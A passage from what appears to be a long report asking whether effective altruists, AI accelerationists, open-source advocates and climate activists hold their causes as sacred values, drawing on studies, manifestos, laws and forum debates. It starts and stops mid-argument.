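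People who stop worrying about AI risk may also stop forecasting. A survey of active forecasters would then find few large changes of mind, even if many had happened.

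## Does effective altruism's habit of comparing costs protect against sacred values?

To decide where to send money, effective altruists multiply the chance that a project will work by the number of people it would help, divide by the cost, and compare the result with what the same money could do elsewhere. On this scale, a charity that prevents a death for $3,500 ranks above one that prevents a death for $35,000, regardless of what the victims would have died of or where they live. People who routinely weigh lives against budgets, as Tetlock's hospital manager did, might be less likely to treat any cause, including AI safety, as something that can't be traded off against other goods.

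### Lives and dollars on one scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays influenced many people in effective altruism and AI safety, set out the reasoning in a January 2008 blog post, "Circular Altruism". The later book version, *Feeling Moral*, begins with a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500. Most people choose the certainty, but when the same choice is described as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths, most choose the gamble. Yudkowsky thinks they are responding to how the wording feels. He tells readers to "shut up and multiply", which here favours the gamble because it saves 450 lives on average.

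He then applies this to money. A $700,000 fundraiser could pay for one bone marrow transplant, or for mosquito nets that would prevent about 200 children from dying of malaria. He mentions the research on sacred values. He also describes a government agency that rejected a report on a cost-effective project because nobody could put a dollar value on human life, and then did not carry out the project. He names neither the agency nor the project, so the story illustrates his point but isn't evidence for it.

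Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable* applies this reasoning to guilt. Someone who feels guilty for not campaigning against every injustice can compare how much good campaigning and donating do, and give money instead. Since nobody does all the good they could, Alexander suggests giving 10% of income and not agonising over the rest. Berg (2024) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, as saying that there is no "privileged stopping point", and notes that even some defenders of the 10% figure admit it is arbitrary. People seldom say that about a sacred rule.

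### Why most donors choose differently

Most people do not choose charities by comparing how much good their money would do. According to *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014), some charities save lives up to a thousand times more cheaply than others, yet donors often favour whichever charity spends least on administration. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated earlier experiments using a sample of 1,403 Americans. Participants preferred charities that seemed to waste less (an effect of 0.70 standard deviations) and charities that helped their own group (0.52). They also preferred to divide their money between several charities, although a donor who wanted only to do the most good would usually give it all to the best one.

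People also care about proportions. *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015) describes an experiment in which people were less willing to send clean water that could save 4,500 lives to a refugee camp of 250,000 than to a camp of 11,000. Those lives were about 2% of the larger camp and 41% of the smaller one.

Hardly any of effective altruism's cost comparisons involve a sacred value. In the 2014 study, people who saw one charity at a time gave according to its overheads, but people who saw two side by side gave according to how many lives each would save. They were willing to compare lives and dollars once the comparison was easy. Effective altruism therefore mostly supplies missing information and corrects a few habits. A member's comfort with ranking charities does not show that they would trade away what they hold sacred.

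### Evidence that the habit works

Effective altruists apply the method even to acts that outsiders might call heroic. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, one critic judged Reichstadter's 2025 fast by its likely effects. The commenter saw no chance that it would force the company to act, and thought it highly unlikely to bring wider publicity because AI safety was not about to become a public issue. That forecast looks wrong after the marches and sign-ups of 2026, but it could at least be checked against events. *Cost, not sacrifice*, another post on the forum, urges altruists to regard what they give up as their own choice, not as something guilt demands of them.

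A similar pattern appears in *Kidneys, trade, sacredness, and space travel*, a discussion on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. One commenter argues that a life has a price whether or not anyone is outraged, because somebody has to pay for the heart transplant. Another is wary of legal kidney sales because buyers would mislead sellers about the health risks. Evidence from a well-regulated market could answer that objection, but not the objection that selling organs is wrong in itself.

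Estimates have also changed where effective altruists put money and effort. GiveWell, a charity evaluator closely tied to the movement, stopped recommending No Lean Season in 2018 after a large trial failed to show the expected benefits. The programme helped poor people in rural Bangladesh travel for seasonal work, and the charity running it closed it the following year. In 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had long given advice on many causes, decided to concentrate on AI because it thought very capable systems might arrive soon.

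Both decisions were fairly easy tests. Few people had built their lives around No Lean Season, and 80,000 Hours was moving towards the cause that many of its staff already thought most important. It would be stronger evidence if a large funder left AI safety because its estimate of the danger had fallen. It is hard to say how much of members' flexibility comes from training, since people who dislike putting a price on a life are unlikely to join.

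### When the stakes are enormous

A calculation can also produce a priority that nothing could change. Suppose, using Yudkowsky's figures, that $700 million spent on mosquito nets would save 200,000 children, and that the same sum spent on AI safety would slightly reduce the probability of human extinction. The reduction needed to save as many lives on average depends on how many lives would be lost to extinction.

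| Lives lost through extinction | Reduction in probability that equals the nets |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10 trillion (including many future generations) | 1 in 50 million |
| 10⁵² (including a civilisation spread across space) | 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁶ |

The largest figure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who once estimated how much life the future could hold at 10⁵⁴. A critic whom Slate Star Codex quotes at length repeats Bostrom's argument that, even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than a billion lives a hundred billion times over. (The inputs as quoted multiply to a trillion times more than that, but either number swamps everything else.)

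Suppose a donor expects the AI project to reduce the risk by 1 in 20,000, and then an evaluation persuades her the true figure is 1 in 100,000. If she counts only people alive now, the expected benefit falls from 400,000 lives to 80,000, and she should switch to the nets. If she counts 10 trillion lives, it falls from 500 million to 100 million, and she should continue. If she counts 10⁵² lives, no evaluation could make her switch, because the reduction in risk would have to be too small for anyone to measure, and to an observer she would look like someone who never trades her cause for anything else.

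A calculated priority normally falls when the probability or the cost changes enough, and a sacred one does not. When no realistic change would be enough, an observer can ask other questions. One is whether a donor would move her money from AI to preventing engineered pandemics if that reduced the risk of extinction more per dollar. By her own calculation she should, however large the future is. Another is whether she would stop funding a project that turned out to raise the risk slightly. A donor who hesitated over either question would seem to be attached to the AI cause itself. Someone who held human survival sacred would answer yes to both, so the questions cannot show whether a donor would trade survival for anything else.

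People defend long shots with a chain of small steps. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with a reader who would rather take a coin flip that saves five lives than save one for certain, and a coin flip that saves 15 than save five for certain. The essay argues that this reader should also give up saving one person for certain to take a bet that saves 15 if two coins both land heads and nobody otherwise. The step is attractive, but it can be repeated. If each further flip triples the number of lives, then after 20 flips the reader is choosing a one-in-a-million chance, roughly, to save 5.8 billion people over saving one person for certain. Many people will refuse at some point before that, although they may find it hard to say which step was wrong.

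Some of the resistance has come from inside the movement. In *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led a major funder of AI safety, said it was right to be interested in global catastrophes generally, not only in those that threaten extinction. His view matters because the enormous numbers appear only when someone treats extinction as a different kind of loss from the death of several billion people.

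The case for working on AI safety does not need the enormous numbers either. The median worried participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study ended with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. To someone who thinks the risk is near that, reducing it by 0.1 percentage points seems achievable, and would save eight million living people on average. This version of the argument still depends on evidence, because a much lower estimate of the risk would weaken it. The critic on Slate Star Codex objects that such probabilities are "literally just made up", which is a fair complaint about many of them. But a donor who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide where to give, and that decision implies an estimate.

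Comparing costs also offers little protection against extreme acts. After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, Transformer observed that utilitarian reasoning could make violence look like the lesser evil to someone who expected everyone to die. In that case, a sacred rule against killing would protect better than a willingness to weigh every value against the others.

### Bostrom puts a price on extinction

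Bostrom did much to persuade people that preventing extinction should come before almost everything else, yet he is also the clearest example in this debate of someone who trades extinction risk against other goods. In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

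His simplest model calculates when launching superintelligence immediately would raise the life expectancy of people alive today. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeded and everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. A launch with probability *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the launch would raise life expectancy at risks up to 33%.

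Waiting is another option, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the delay that maximises life expectancy gives the results below.

| Annual fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months |

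If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. Waiting another year would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year. If research progresses very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths, and if it progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough.

In later models, Bostrom tries giving extra years of life less value the more of them a person already has, because most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. This makes longer delays worthwhile. He also expects safety research to progress fastest just after a powerful system exists, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release. If new medicines were about to slow ageing by 90%, he thinks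 it might be better to wait 50 years. Bostrom's answers depend on the inputs, whereas a person who held survival sacred would not need such a model.

However, he gets these answers by counting only people who are alive now. He notes that in 2003 he had shown that very long delays could be justified if future generations also counted. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he originally planned to analyse that view too, but left it for future work that "might never get done". The paper therefore shows how much the answer depends on who is counted, which no evidence about AI can settle. It does not show that Bostrom would accept a 97% risk of extinction, or that evidence changed his mind. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper similarly suggests that the paper's view might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories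 each get some of the votes.

The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Jack Clark was less cautious in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), where he wrote that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". Clark co-founded and works for Anthropic, which would profit if people agreed.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read the paper as mostly favouring a rush and called that position "abhorrent". The word recalls the outrage that taboo trade-offs provoke, but he added "given the present circumstances", which suggests that he might accept faster development if circumstances changed. He also fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so he has an ordinary reason to be angry. Even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a delay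 that Bostrom takes to be very long.

### Can the method itself become sacred?

People who refuse to treat any cause as sacred may still treat their method of choosing causes as sacred. Some of Yudkowsky's language lends itself to this. He compares the fierceness of maximising to "the bare sword of the law", and promises that those who "wholeheartedly pursue the Way" will gain something from rationality in return.

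The economist Robin Hanson offers a theory of how this might happen in a series of blog posts on the sacred. He suggests that sharing something sacred binds a group together, and that members see it the same way by viewing it from a distance, in idealised terms and with little practical detail. If he is right, a spreadsheet that compares the price of mosquito nets is unlikely to become sacred, because using it means examining and arguing about details. The phrase "doing the most good" is a much better candidate, because members can revere it together while they disagree about what it requires, much as people on both sides of a war can revere peace.

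Impartiality is another possible sacred value. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, a 2026 psychology paper, distinguishes impartial concern for people near and far from a focus on helping the greatest number. Members often revise their views on what helps the greatest number, but many would probably refuse any sum to declare that a child in Malawi matters less than a child in their own town. Their calculations depend on that refusal, because without it they would have no single scale for comparing the two children. Holding impartiality sacred does not stop anyone from changing their views on AI, since impartiality concerns whose lives count, which is a separate question from what threatens them.

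A sacred attachment to the method of comparing costs would do more harm, because members might then reject evidence that it fails. Effective altruists can reply that the method can be tested by its own standard, which is how much good it does. If donors who relied on cost-effectiveness estimates did less good than donors who relied on long experience of a place, members ought to use the estimates less. Researchers could ask members whether they would do so, and how large the difference would have to be.

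## Do AI optimists treat progress, open source or the freedom to build as sacred?

AI optimists mostly defend fast AI development by the results they expect, such as cures for diseases, higher wages and cheaper goods. Evidence could show that these expectations are wrong. But some optimists also say that nobody may bargain away technological progress, openly released models or the right to build, which sounds more like a sacred value. Nobody appears to have published a survey or interview study of accelerationists, so the evidence consists of manifestos, laws and the conduct of companies and politicians. It probably over-represents the most fervent optimists, because people with mild opinions rarely write manifestos.

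### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

The optimists' best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and invests in AI companies. The firm was still promoting the essay on 1 January 2026, when it reposted a podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023). Much of the essay's language is religious. Andreessen announces "the good news", lists "Patron Saints" and calls advancing technology one of the most virtuous things people can do. Max Olson, a sympathetic reader, asked whether the ideology was slowly turning into a religion.

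Writers often borrow religious words for effect, so Andreessen's argument about deaths is better evidence of what he would refuse to trade. He writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". Critics of AI companies often describe fast development as a taboo trade-off, in which investors risk other people's lives for money. Andreessen points to the patients who would die waiting for cures, which makes it a tragic trade-off, with lives on both sides. People are more likely to accept trade-offs of that kind.

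But he counts only the lives lost to delay. By calling those deaths murder, he casts the people who want to slow AI as taboo-breakers. In reply, Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could, just as theoretically, end.

Anyone who weighs deaths from delaying AI against deaths from extinction has to estimate both. About 62 million people die each year, at Bostrom's rate of 170,000 a day. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6.2 million deaths. The delay would save as many of the 8 billion people alive today, on average, if the safety research done in that year cut the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points. If the research cut the risk by half a percentage point, the delay would save 40 million on average. Andreessen may think the research would not reduce the risk at all, but he does not argue this in the manifesto.

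The reasoning behind the word "murder" is also too broad. It would make an investor guilty for backing a video game instead of a cancer laboratory, since his money might have saved someone. Fortune also doubted that anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine. Campaigners such as PauseAI want to stop only the most advanced systems, so part of the dispute is the factual question of whether halting those systems would hold back medical research. If specialised medical AI can progress without them, a halt would cause far fewer deaths than Andreessen implies.

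Other parts of the manifesto are hard to test. Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. Someone who accepts this can treat every harm from AI as a reason to build more of it. He also lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign "against technology and against life". The outrage Tetlock measured includes a wish to break off contact, but Andreessen invites his opponents to join him. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, although he attributes his opponents' views to resentment.

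Most of the essay is ordinary economic argument. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value, while the rest goes to society. This partly answers the charge that only investors gain from faster development. But the figure is an average for past inventions, and it does not show who would be harmed by a catastrophe.

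### Faith in the process

The accelerationists' own writings come closer to treating progress as an end in itself. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022. The name is a pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a start-up that designs AI hardware. Two months later he and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which combines an argument from physics with one about markets.

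Jezos and bayeslord start from physics. They write that matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures energy and uses it up faster. In their view, living things do this well and intelligent ones do it better, so the universe favours futures with more life and intelligence. They want to follow this "will of the universe", and describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

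Their market argument starts from the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. They conclude that a society adapts faster when people try many different things. They argue that regulators reduce this variety and rely on models too simple to predict how a complex society will respond.

The argument about regulators is an ordinary empirical claim, which researchers could test by comparing strictly and loosely regulated industries. Fisher's theorem serves as an analogy, and it is weakest for the risks that most worry AI safety campaigners. Variety helps a population because the failures die out and the successes multiply, but if an experiment with AI destroyed the only civilisation we have, there would be no others left to benefit.

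The physics does not show what anyone should want. One commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients to return to the soil. Accelerationists could answer that they chose the growth of intelligence as their aim and merely find it encouraging that physics favours it. In that case, that growth is the most likely candidate for a sacred value in their writings.

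Jezos and bayeslord add that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. Someone who holds that view may not see a future in which machines replace people as a catastrophe. No forecast could settle that disagreement with the AI safety movement. Andreessen lists both writers among his patron saints, but he also writes that technology and markets serve people, so accelerationists differ on this point.

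It is unclear how literally to take these statements. The e/acc principles are presented as "quickly put together" notes, and Jezos introduced the movement with a joke about the online subculture that produced it. An admirer wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that he was "more moderate in practice". Van Leeuwen's distinction between factual belief and religious credence may apply here, since people can profess faith in acceleration online and still want safety checks on the technology they use.

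### Open source as a moral cause

An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A fully open-source release usually also includes the code and information about the training data. Advocates argue that open release protects liberty, because no company or government can withdraw the model, secretly change it or decide what people may ask it. Safety researchers worry about open release because a developer can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

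Software developers were treating openness as a moral cause long before current AI. In 1984 the programmer Richard Stallman resigned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to write an operating system that anyone could use, study, change and share. He later said that the more practical supporters of open source might ask for a copy of an excellent closed-source program, whereas a free-software activist would turn it down to stay free. This is very close to the standard test of a sacred value, and Stallman's resignation is the kind of sacrifice that researchers look for.

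Meta has been the most prominent corporate advocate of open models. In a July 2024 letter its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source necessary for a good AI future. He also said it suited Meta because the company did not make its money by selling access to models. Even then, the licence for Meta's Llama models required very large competitors to ask permission to use them. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly.

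In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, a closed model. On 10 August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and the Hindustan Times reported that Zuckerberg was urging the United States to lower barriers to open models. In September ETV Bharat reported that he had cited a delay to a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

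Meta released Llama's successor as a closed model, which a company that held openness sacred would not have done. Its choices look commercial, possibly with some attention to risk. They are weak evidence about the volunteers and academics who work on open models, some of whom may feel as Stallman does. Researchers could ask them whether they would use a closed model that did their work much better, and whether they would withhold an open one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

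### The right to compute

Laws on the "right to compute" use the language of fundamental rights. Montana's governor signed the first such law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a right to own and use computing tools from the state constitution's protections of property and free expression. The state may restrict that right only where doing so is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

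Under this test, which American lawyers call strict scrutiny, officials can't restrict computing merely because the benefits would slightly outweigh the drawbacks. The test still allows exceptions, and the act lists preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and abating nuisances caused by data centres, which could include noise. The act also requires anyone who uses AI to help control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. In Baron and Spranca's terms, the legislators chose the answer that a restriction is acceptable if the benefits are great enough.

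Supporters of a right to compute even advertise its limits. In *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, calls access to computing a natural extension of existing rights and praises Montana for requiring a shutdown mechanism that returns control to humans. Montana's final act contains no such requirement, although an earlier version of its title mentioned one. People who held the freedom to build sacred would be unlikely to praise such a restriction.

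Supporters of New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill appealed to both rights and practical benefits. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, presented the bill as a matter of constitutional rights and as essential for innovation in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, from ALEC Action, the advocacy arm of a conservative network of state legislators, appealed to free expression and property rights, and to the fear of losing ground to foreign rivals. The bill went to further study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Legislators in Ohio and South Carolina have introduced similar bills.

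Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* suggests a simpler explanation, noting that these bills conveniently appeared while large corporations were racing to build data centres. Commercial interest probably explains much of the lobbying, but that doesn't show that every legislator who voted for the bills was serving a company. The Montana senate passed its version unanimously.

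### A vow and an accord on the same day

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit noted that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

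Someone who absolutely refused to regulate could have signed the accord, because under it the government forces nobody to do anything. So could someone who preferred light rules, or who wanted to please the companies while reassuring voters. The accord would have been a much better test if it had included binding limits in exchange for something Trump wanted, such as matching limits in China.

### Sacrifice, loyalty and violence

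There is even less evidence about optimists on the other markers that researchers could apply to the safety movement. Visible sacrifice is rare. No accelerationist appears to have gone on a hunger strike, and prominent ones such as Andreessen and Verdon would profit if others followed their advice. They may sincerely believe what they advocate, but they sacrifice little by advocating it, so their advocacy is weak evidence of devotion. Those who left AI safety for acceleration may have given up more.

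Andreessen's argument implies that it matters a great deal how soon the benefits arrive, since every month of delay has victims. Jezos and bayeslord care about a distant goal, the spread of intelligence beyond the solar system, and might campaign just as hard if it were a thousand years away. Nobody has measured whether either group feels fused with technology, or whether its members would keep their views if their friends gave those views up.

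Reporters do not appear to have linked any accelerationist to an attack on an AI safety campaigner. Fusion also tends to lead to violence when people see an immediate threat to themselves, and accelerationists are less likely to see one. But Weiss-Blatt's concern about talk of extinction also applies to talk of murder, since an unstable listener might act on the claim that campaigners are killing the sick.

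### How the optimists reply

Andreessen anticipated the charge of religious zeal. "We are not Utopians", he writes, and he describes his outlook as taking people as they are, testing ideas empirically and leaving people free to choose. One of his arguments for markets is that they divert people who would otherwise start religions. In a June 2023 essay, he had already called concern about AI risk a cult. Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, summarises the manifesto as a substantive optimism that technology and growth can improve people's lives. The New Atlantis presents accelerationism as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley.

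Much of this is fair. A person who expects AI to prevent millions of deaths has a strong ordinary reason to want it soon, and would sound impatient even if they held nothing sacred. Critics also go too far when they dismiss the whole philosophy as cover for business. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, for example, describes effective altruism and e/acc as a thin veneer over the industry's usual impulses. But someone who tests ideas empirically should be able to say what result would make them slow down. Andreessen's manifesto contains no such result, although both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study named some.

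### What would separate the motives

Sacred commitment, commercial interest and cost–benefit reasoning all support building fast when AI is profitable and seems beneficial. They lead to different conclusions if AI stops being profitable or no longer seems beneficial.

| Situation | Someone who holds openness or the freedom to build sacred | Someone protecting a business | Someone weighing costs and benefits |
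|---|---|---|---|
| Open release starts to lose money | Keeps releasing models | Stops | Continues if the public gains enough |
| A strict licensing rule would keep out smaller rivals | Opposes it | Supports it if their company is large | Supports it if it prevents enough harm |
| A government offers cash for a one-year pause | Becomes angrier | Accepts a large enough sum | Accepts if the pause does more good than harm |
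| Strong evidence shows that a model could help someone kill thousands | Still resists restrictions, or sees a tragic choice | Considers liability and reputation | Wants the model withheld |

Researchers could also adapt the peace-deal experiments of Ginges and colleagues. They would show accelerationists a proposal for a one-year pause and randomly add either money for developers or a statement by safety campaigners that some patients will die because of the delay. The money should win over people with a commercial interest and anger those who hold the freedom to build sacred. The statement offers no practical advantage, so it should not sway people with a commercial interest. If it softened anyone's opposition, that would suggest they wanted the other side to recognise what they value.

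## What does climate activism show about a sacred cause that rests on science?

Like AI safety campaigners, climate activists warn of a danger to everyone, many feel strongly attached to their organisations, and some make absolute demands. Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, demanded that the country reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025, and its members blocked roads and invited arrest to support this. The main difference is that experts accept the climate movement's central claim. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research, calls it unequivocal that human activity has warmed the planet. Climate activism is therefore a useful example of a cause that some people may hold sacred but whose factual claims outsiders can check.

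### Is nature a sacred value?

*Ecospirituality* (Billet, Baimel and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 8,795 people in the United States, Canada, Britain and Singapore about whether they saw nature as spiritual and felt awe in it. Even atheists averaged 4.89 on a seven-point scale. People with higher scores were more likely to treat nature as a sacred value, and the link held after the researchers accounted for environmental attitudes, political views and whether people called themselves environmentalists. Among Green Party voters in Canada and Britain, high scorers were also more inclined to vote Green unconditionally than strategically.

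However, the scores were almost unrelated to the environmental policies people preferred. Someone can revere forests without having a view on carbon taxes, and a climate activist may care mainly about people.

People also make exceptions to values about nature that they call absolute. In Baron and Leshner's first experiment, 58% of the 50 students said that cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest was never acceptable, and 36% said the same of a dam that threatened many fish with extinction. About 70% of those who ruled out either action could then think of a benefit that would justify it. Baron and Leshner add that some people who would not destroy a forest for economic gain would do so to avoid a loss, although the same outcome can often be described either way.

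Protected values can also make choices more consistent. A later paper, whose main title is also *Protected Values*, reports an experiment that described the same environmental outcomes in positive or negative terms. Participants with few protected values changed their choices with the wording, much as people do in Yudkowsky's example of 400 lives saved or 100 deaths, but those with strong protected values did not. They also tended to feel a duty to act, whereas earlier research had linked protected values with a refusal to cause harm, even to prevent greater harm. An environmentalist who feels such a duty may accept a damaging measure that prevents something worse, while one who feels only that causing harm is forbidden may refuse it.

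### What moves Extinction Rebellion's activists?

Furlong and Vignoles (2021), in *Social identification in collective climate activism*, surveyed 203 current or potential Extinction Rebellion activists. Their data fitted two routes into activism. In the first, moral conviction was linked to anger, anger to identification with the group, and identification to taking part. In the second, a sense of belonging to humanity was linked to the belief that one's own participation matters, and that belief to identification and taking part. Fear, guilt and hope did not predict who took part. The survey measured ordinary identification, not fusion, and it can't show whether these feelings came before the activism, since protesting may make people angrier and more attached to the group.

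For a larger survey, reported in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026) invited 160,103 subscribers to Extinction Rebellion UK's mailing list and analysed 1,375 responses, under 1% of those invited. The median age was 63, and 13% said police had arrested them. People who had experienced more repression, such as surveillance, arrest or fines, were more willing to break rules, for example by blocking roads (a standardised coefficient of 0.30). Identification with the environmental movement predicted this willingness only weakly (0.09), and hardly at all (0.03) once the researchers accounted for repression and people's emotional reactions to it.

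People who believed the movement could achieve its political aims were no more willing to break rules than those who did not. This fits Atran's claim that devoted actors do not weigh their chances of success. But people who thought their own participation made a difference were somewhat more willing, so they did care about results. It is unclear whether repression emboldened anyone, because the boldest activists are the most likely to be arrested. The researchers controlled for how often people had attended events, but someone can attend many events without risking arrest.

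A strong sense of danger does not necessarily lead to disruptive protest. Uysal (2024), in *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, reports four studies with 1,027 participants in Germany. People who identified more strongly as activists were readier for both confrontational and non-confrontational action, but expecting climate change to become an existential threat was associated with readiness for the non-confrontational kind. A similar pattern might partly explain why, as Pho noticed, AI safety advocates express urgency but are reluctant to take drastic measures.

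### Fusion and donations

The best-known study of fusion with an environmental cause followed people who gave to WildCRU after the death of Cecil the lion in 2015. Buhrmester, Burnham and colleagues (2018), in *How Moments Become Movements*, surveyed 160 of these donors that winter and again the following summer. By the second survey, 38% said they had given again. Each extra point on the five-point fusion scale multiplied the odds of another gift by 1.5, which would raise a typical donor's chance from 38% to about 48%.

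Swann and colleagues' 2024 revision of fusion theory summarizes this study in a way that does not match the original paper. The surveys were about six months apart, not nine, and fusion with WildCRU, not with the lion, predicted repeat gifts. Buhrmester and colleagues averaged each donor's fusion across the two surveys, so part of the measure came after the gifts. Some donors may have felt closer to WildCRU because they had given again. The study shows that fusion and giving are correlated among people who already support a cause, but not that fusion came first.

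An experiment gives a better idea of whether increasing fusion increases giving. Reinhardt and Whitehouse (2025), in *What kinds of speeches motivate climate action?*, showed people in the United States, Britain and South Africa one of four short speeches by Ralph Regenvanu, then Vanuatu's climate minister. The speeches appealed to scientific evidence, the injustice of climate change, experiences people everywhere share, or humanity's common ancestry. A control group answered the questions before watching. Participants then decided how much of a possible £10 lottery prize to give to a climate charity. The final sample was 2,705 people.

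All four speeches increased both fusion with humanity and donations. The speech about ancestry increased fusion most but raised no more money than the others. In the control group, people at the bottom of the fusion scale gave £2.08 on average and people at the top gave £3.44, and the correlation between fusion and giving was only .14. Fusion was therefore probably not the main reason the speeches increased donations. An appeal to scientific evidence raised as much money as the two speeches that Reinhardt and Whitehouse had designed to create fusion, contrary to their prediction. Their participants were members of the public, so committed activists might respond differently.

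### Nuclear power and geoengineering

Many environmentalists opposed nuclear power before climate change became their main concern. Reactors emit very little carbon dioxide, which gave them a reason to reconsider, and some did. The British journalist George Monbiot declared his support in March 2011, days after the accident at Fukushima. He argued that a huge earthquake and tsunami had struck an old plant with inadequate safety features, yet nobody was known to have received a lethal dose of radiation, and that the likely alternative to nuclear power was coal. Zion Lights, a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, left the group in 2020 to campaign for nuclear power. Finland's Green party voted to support it in 2022.

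Others did not change their position. Greenpeace still opposes nuclear power, and Germany, where the Greens had campaigned against it for decades, closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning a lot of coal. But opponents also have practical reasons, since new reactors are often late and expensive. The French reactor at Flamanville, due in 2012, joined the grid in 2024. Someone who opposes nuclear power because of delays and expense may be weighing costs as carefully as Monbiot did.

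Geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate to counteract warming, is a harder case. One proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. For someone who holds nature sacred, this is a tragic trade-off, since it would protect nature by interfering with it. In 2021 Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight in Sweden after objections from several environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe. The flight would have tested equipment without releasing any particles. The objectors were concerned about where the research would lead. They argued that the technology could lead to catastrophe and weaken efforts to cut emissions, so their opposition to a harmless test was less absolute than it looks.

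General environmental values do not consistently predict people's views on geoengineering. People who feel that an ecological crisis is close seem more willing to accept it, even though its effects are poorly understood. If so, some people set aside a prohibition on tampering with nature when they think nature is at stake, as Tetlock's account of tragic trade-offs would suggest.

An interviewer could distinguish fixed opposition from the practical kind by asking what evidence would soften it.

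| Reason for opposition | Evidence that should matter for nuclear power | Evidence that should matter for geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| It is dangerous | Health records showing fewer deaths than from fossil fuels | Field trials without unexpected effects |
| It distracts from better solutions | Countries that build reactors also expand wind and solar power | Countries that fund the research keep cutting emissions |
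| It is wrong to interfere with nature in this way | None | None |

Monbiot, Lights and the Finnish Greens show that change is possible, but not how common it is. A survey to measure that would have to ask activists for their reasons as well as their positions, because people in the first and last rows could both call themselves firmly opposed.

### Do activists believe more than the science supports?

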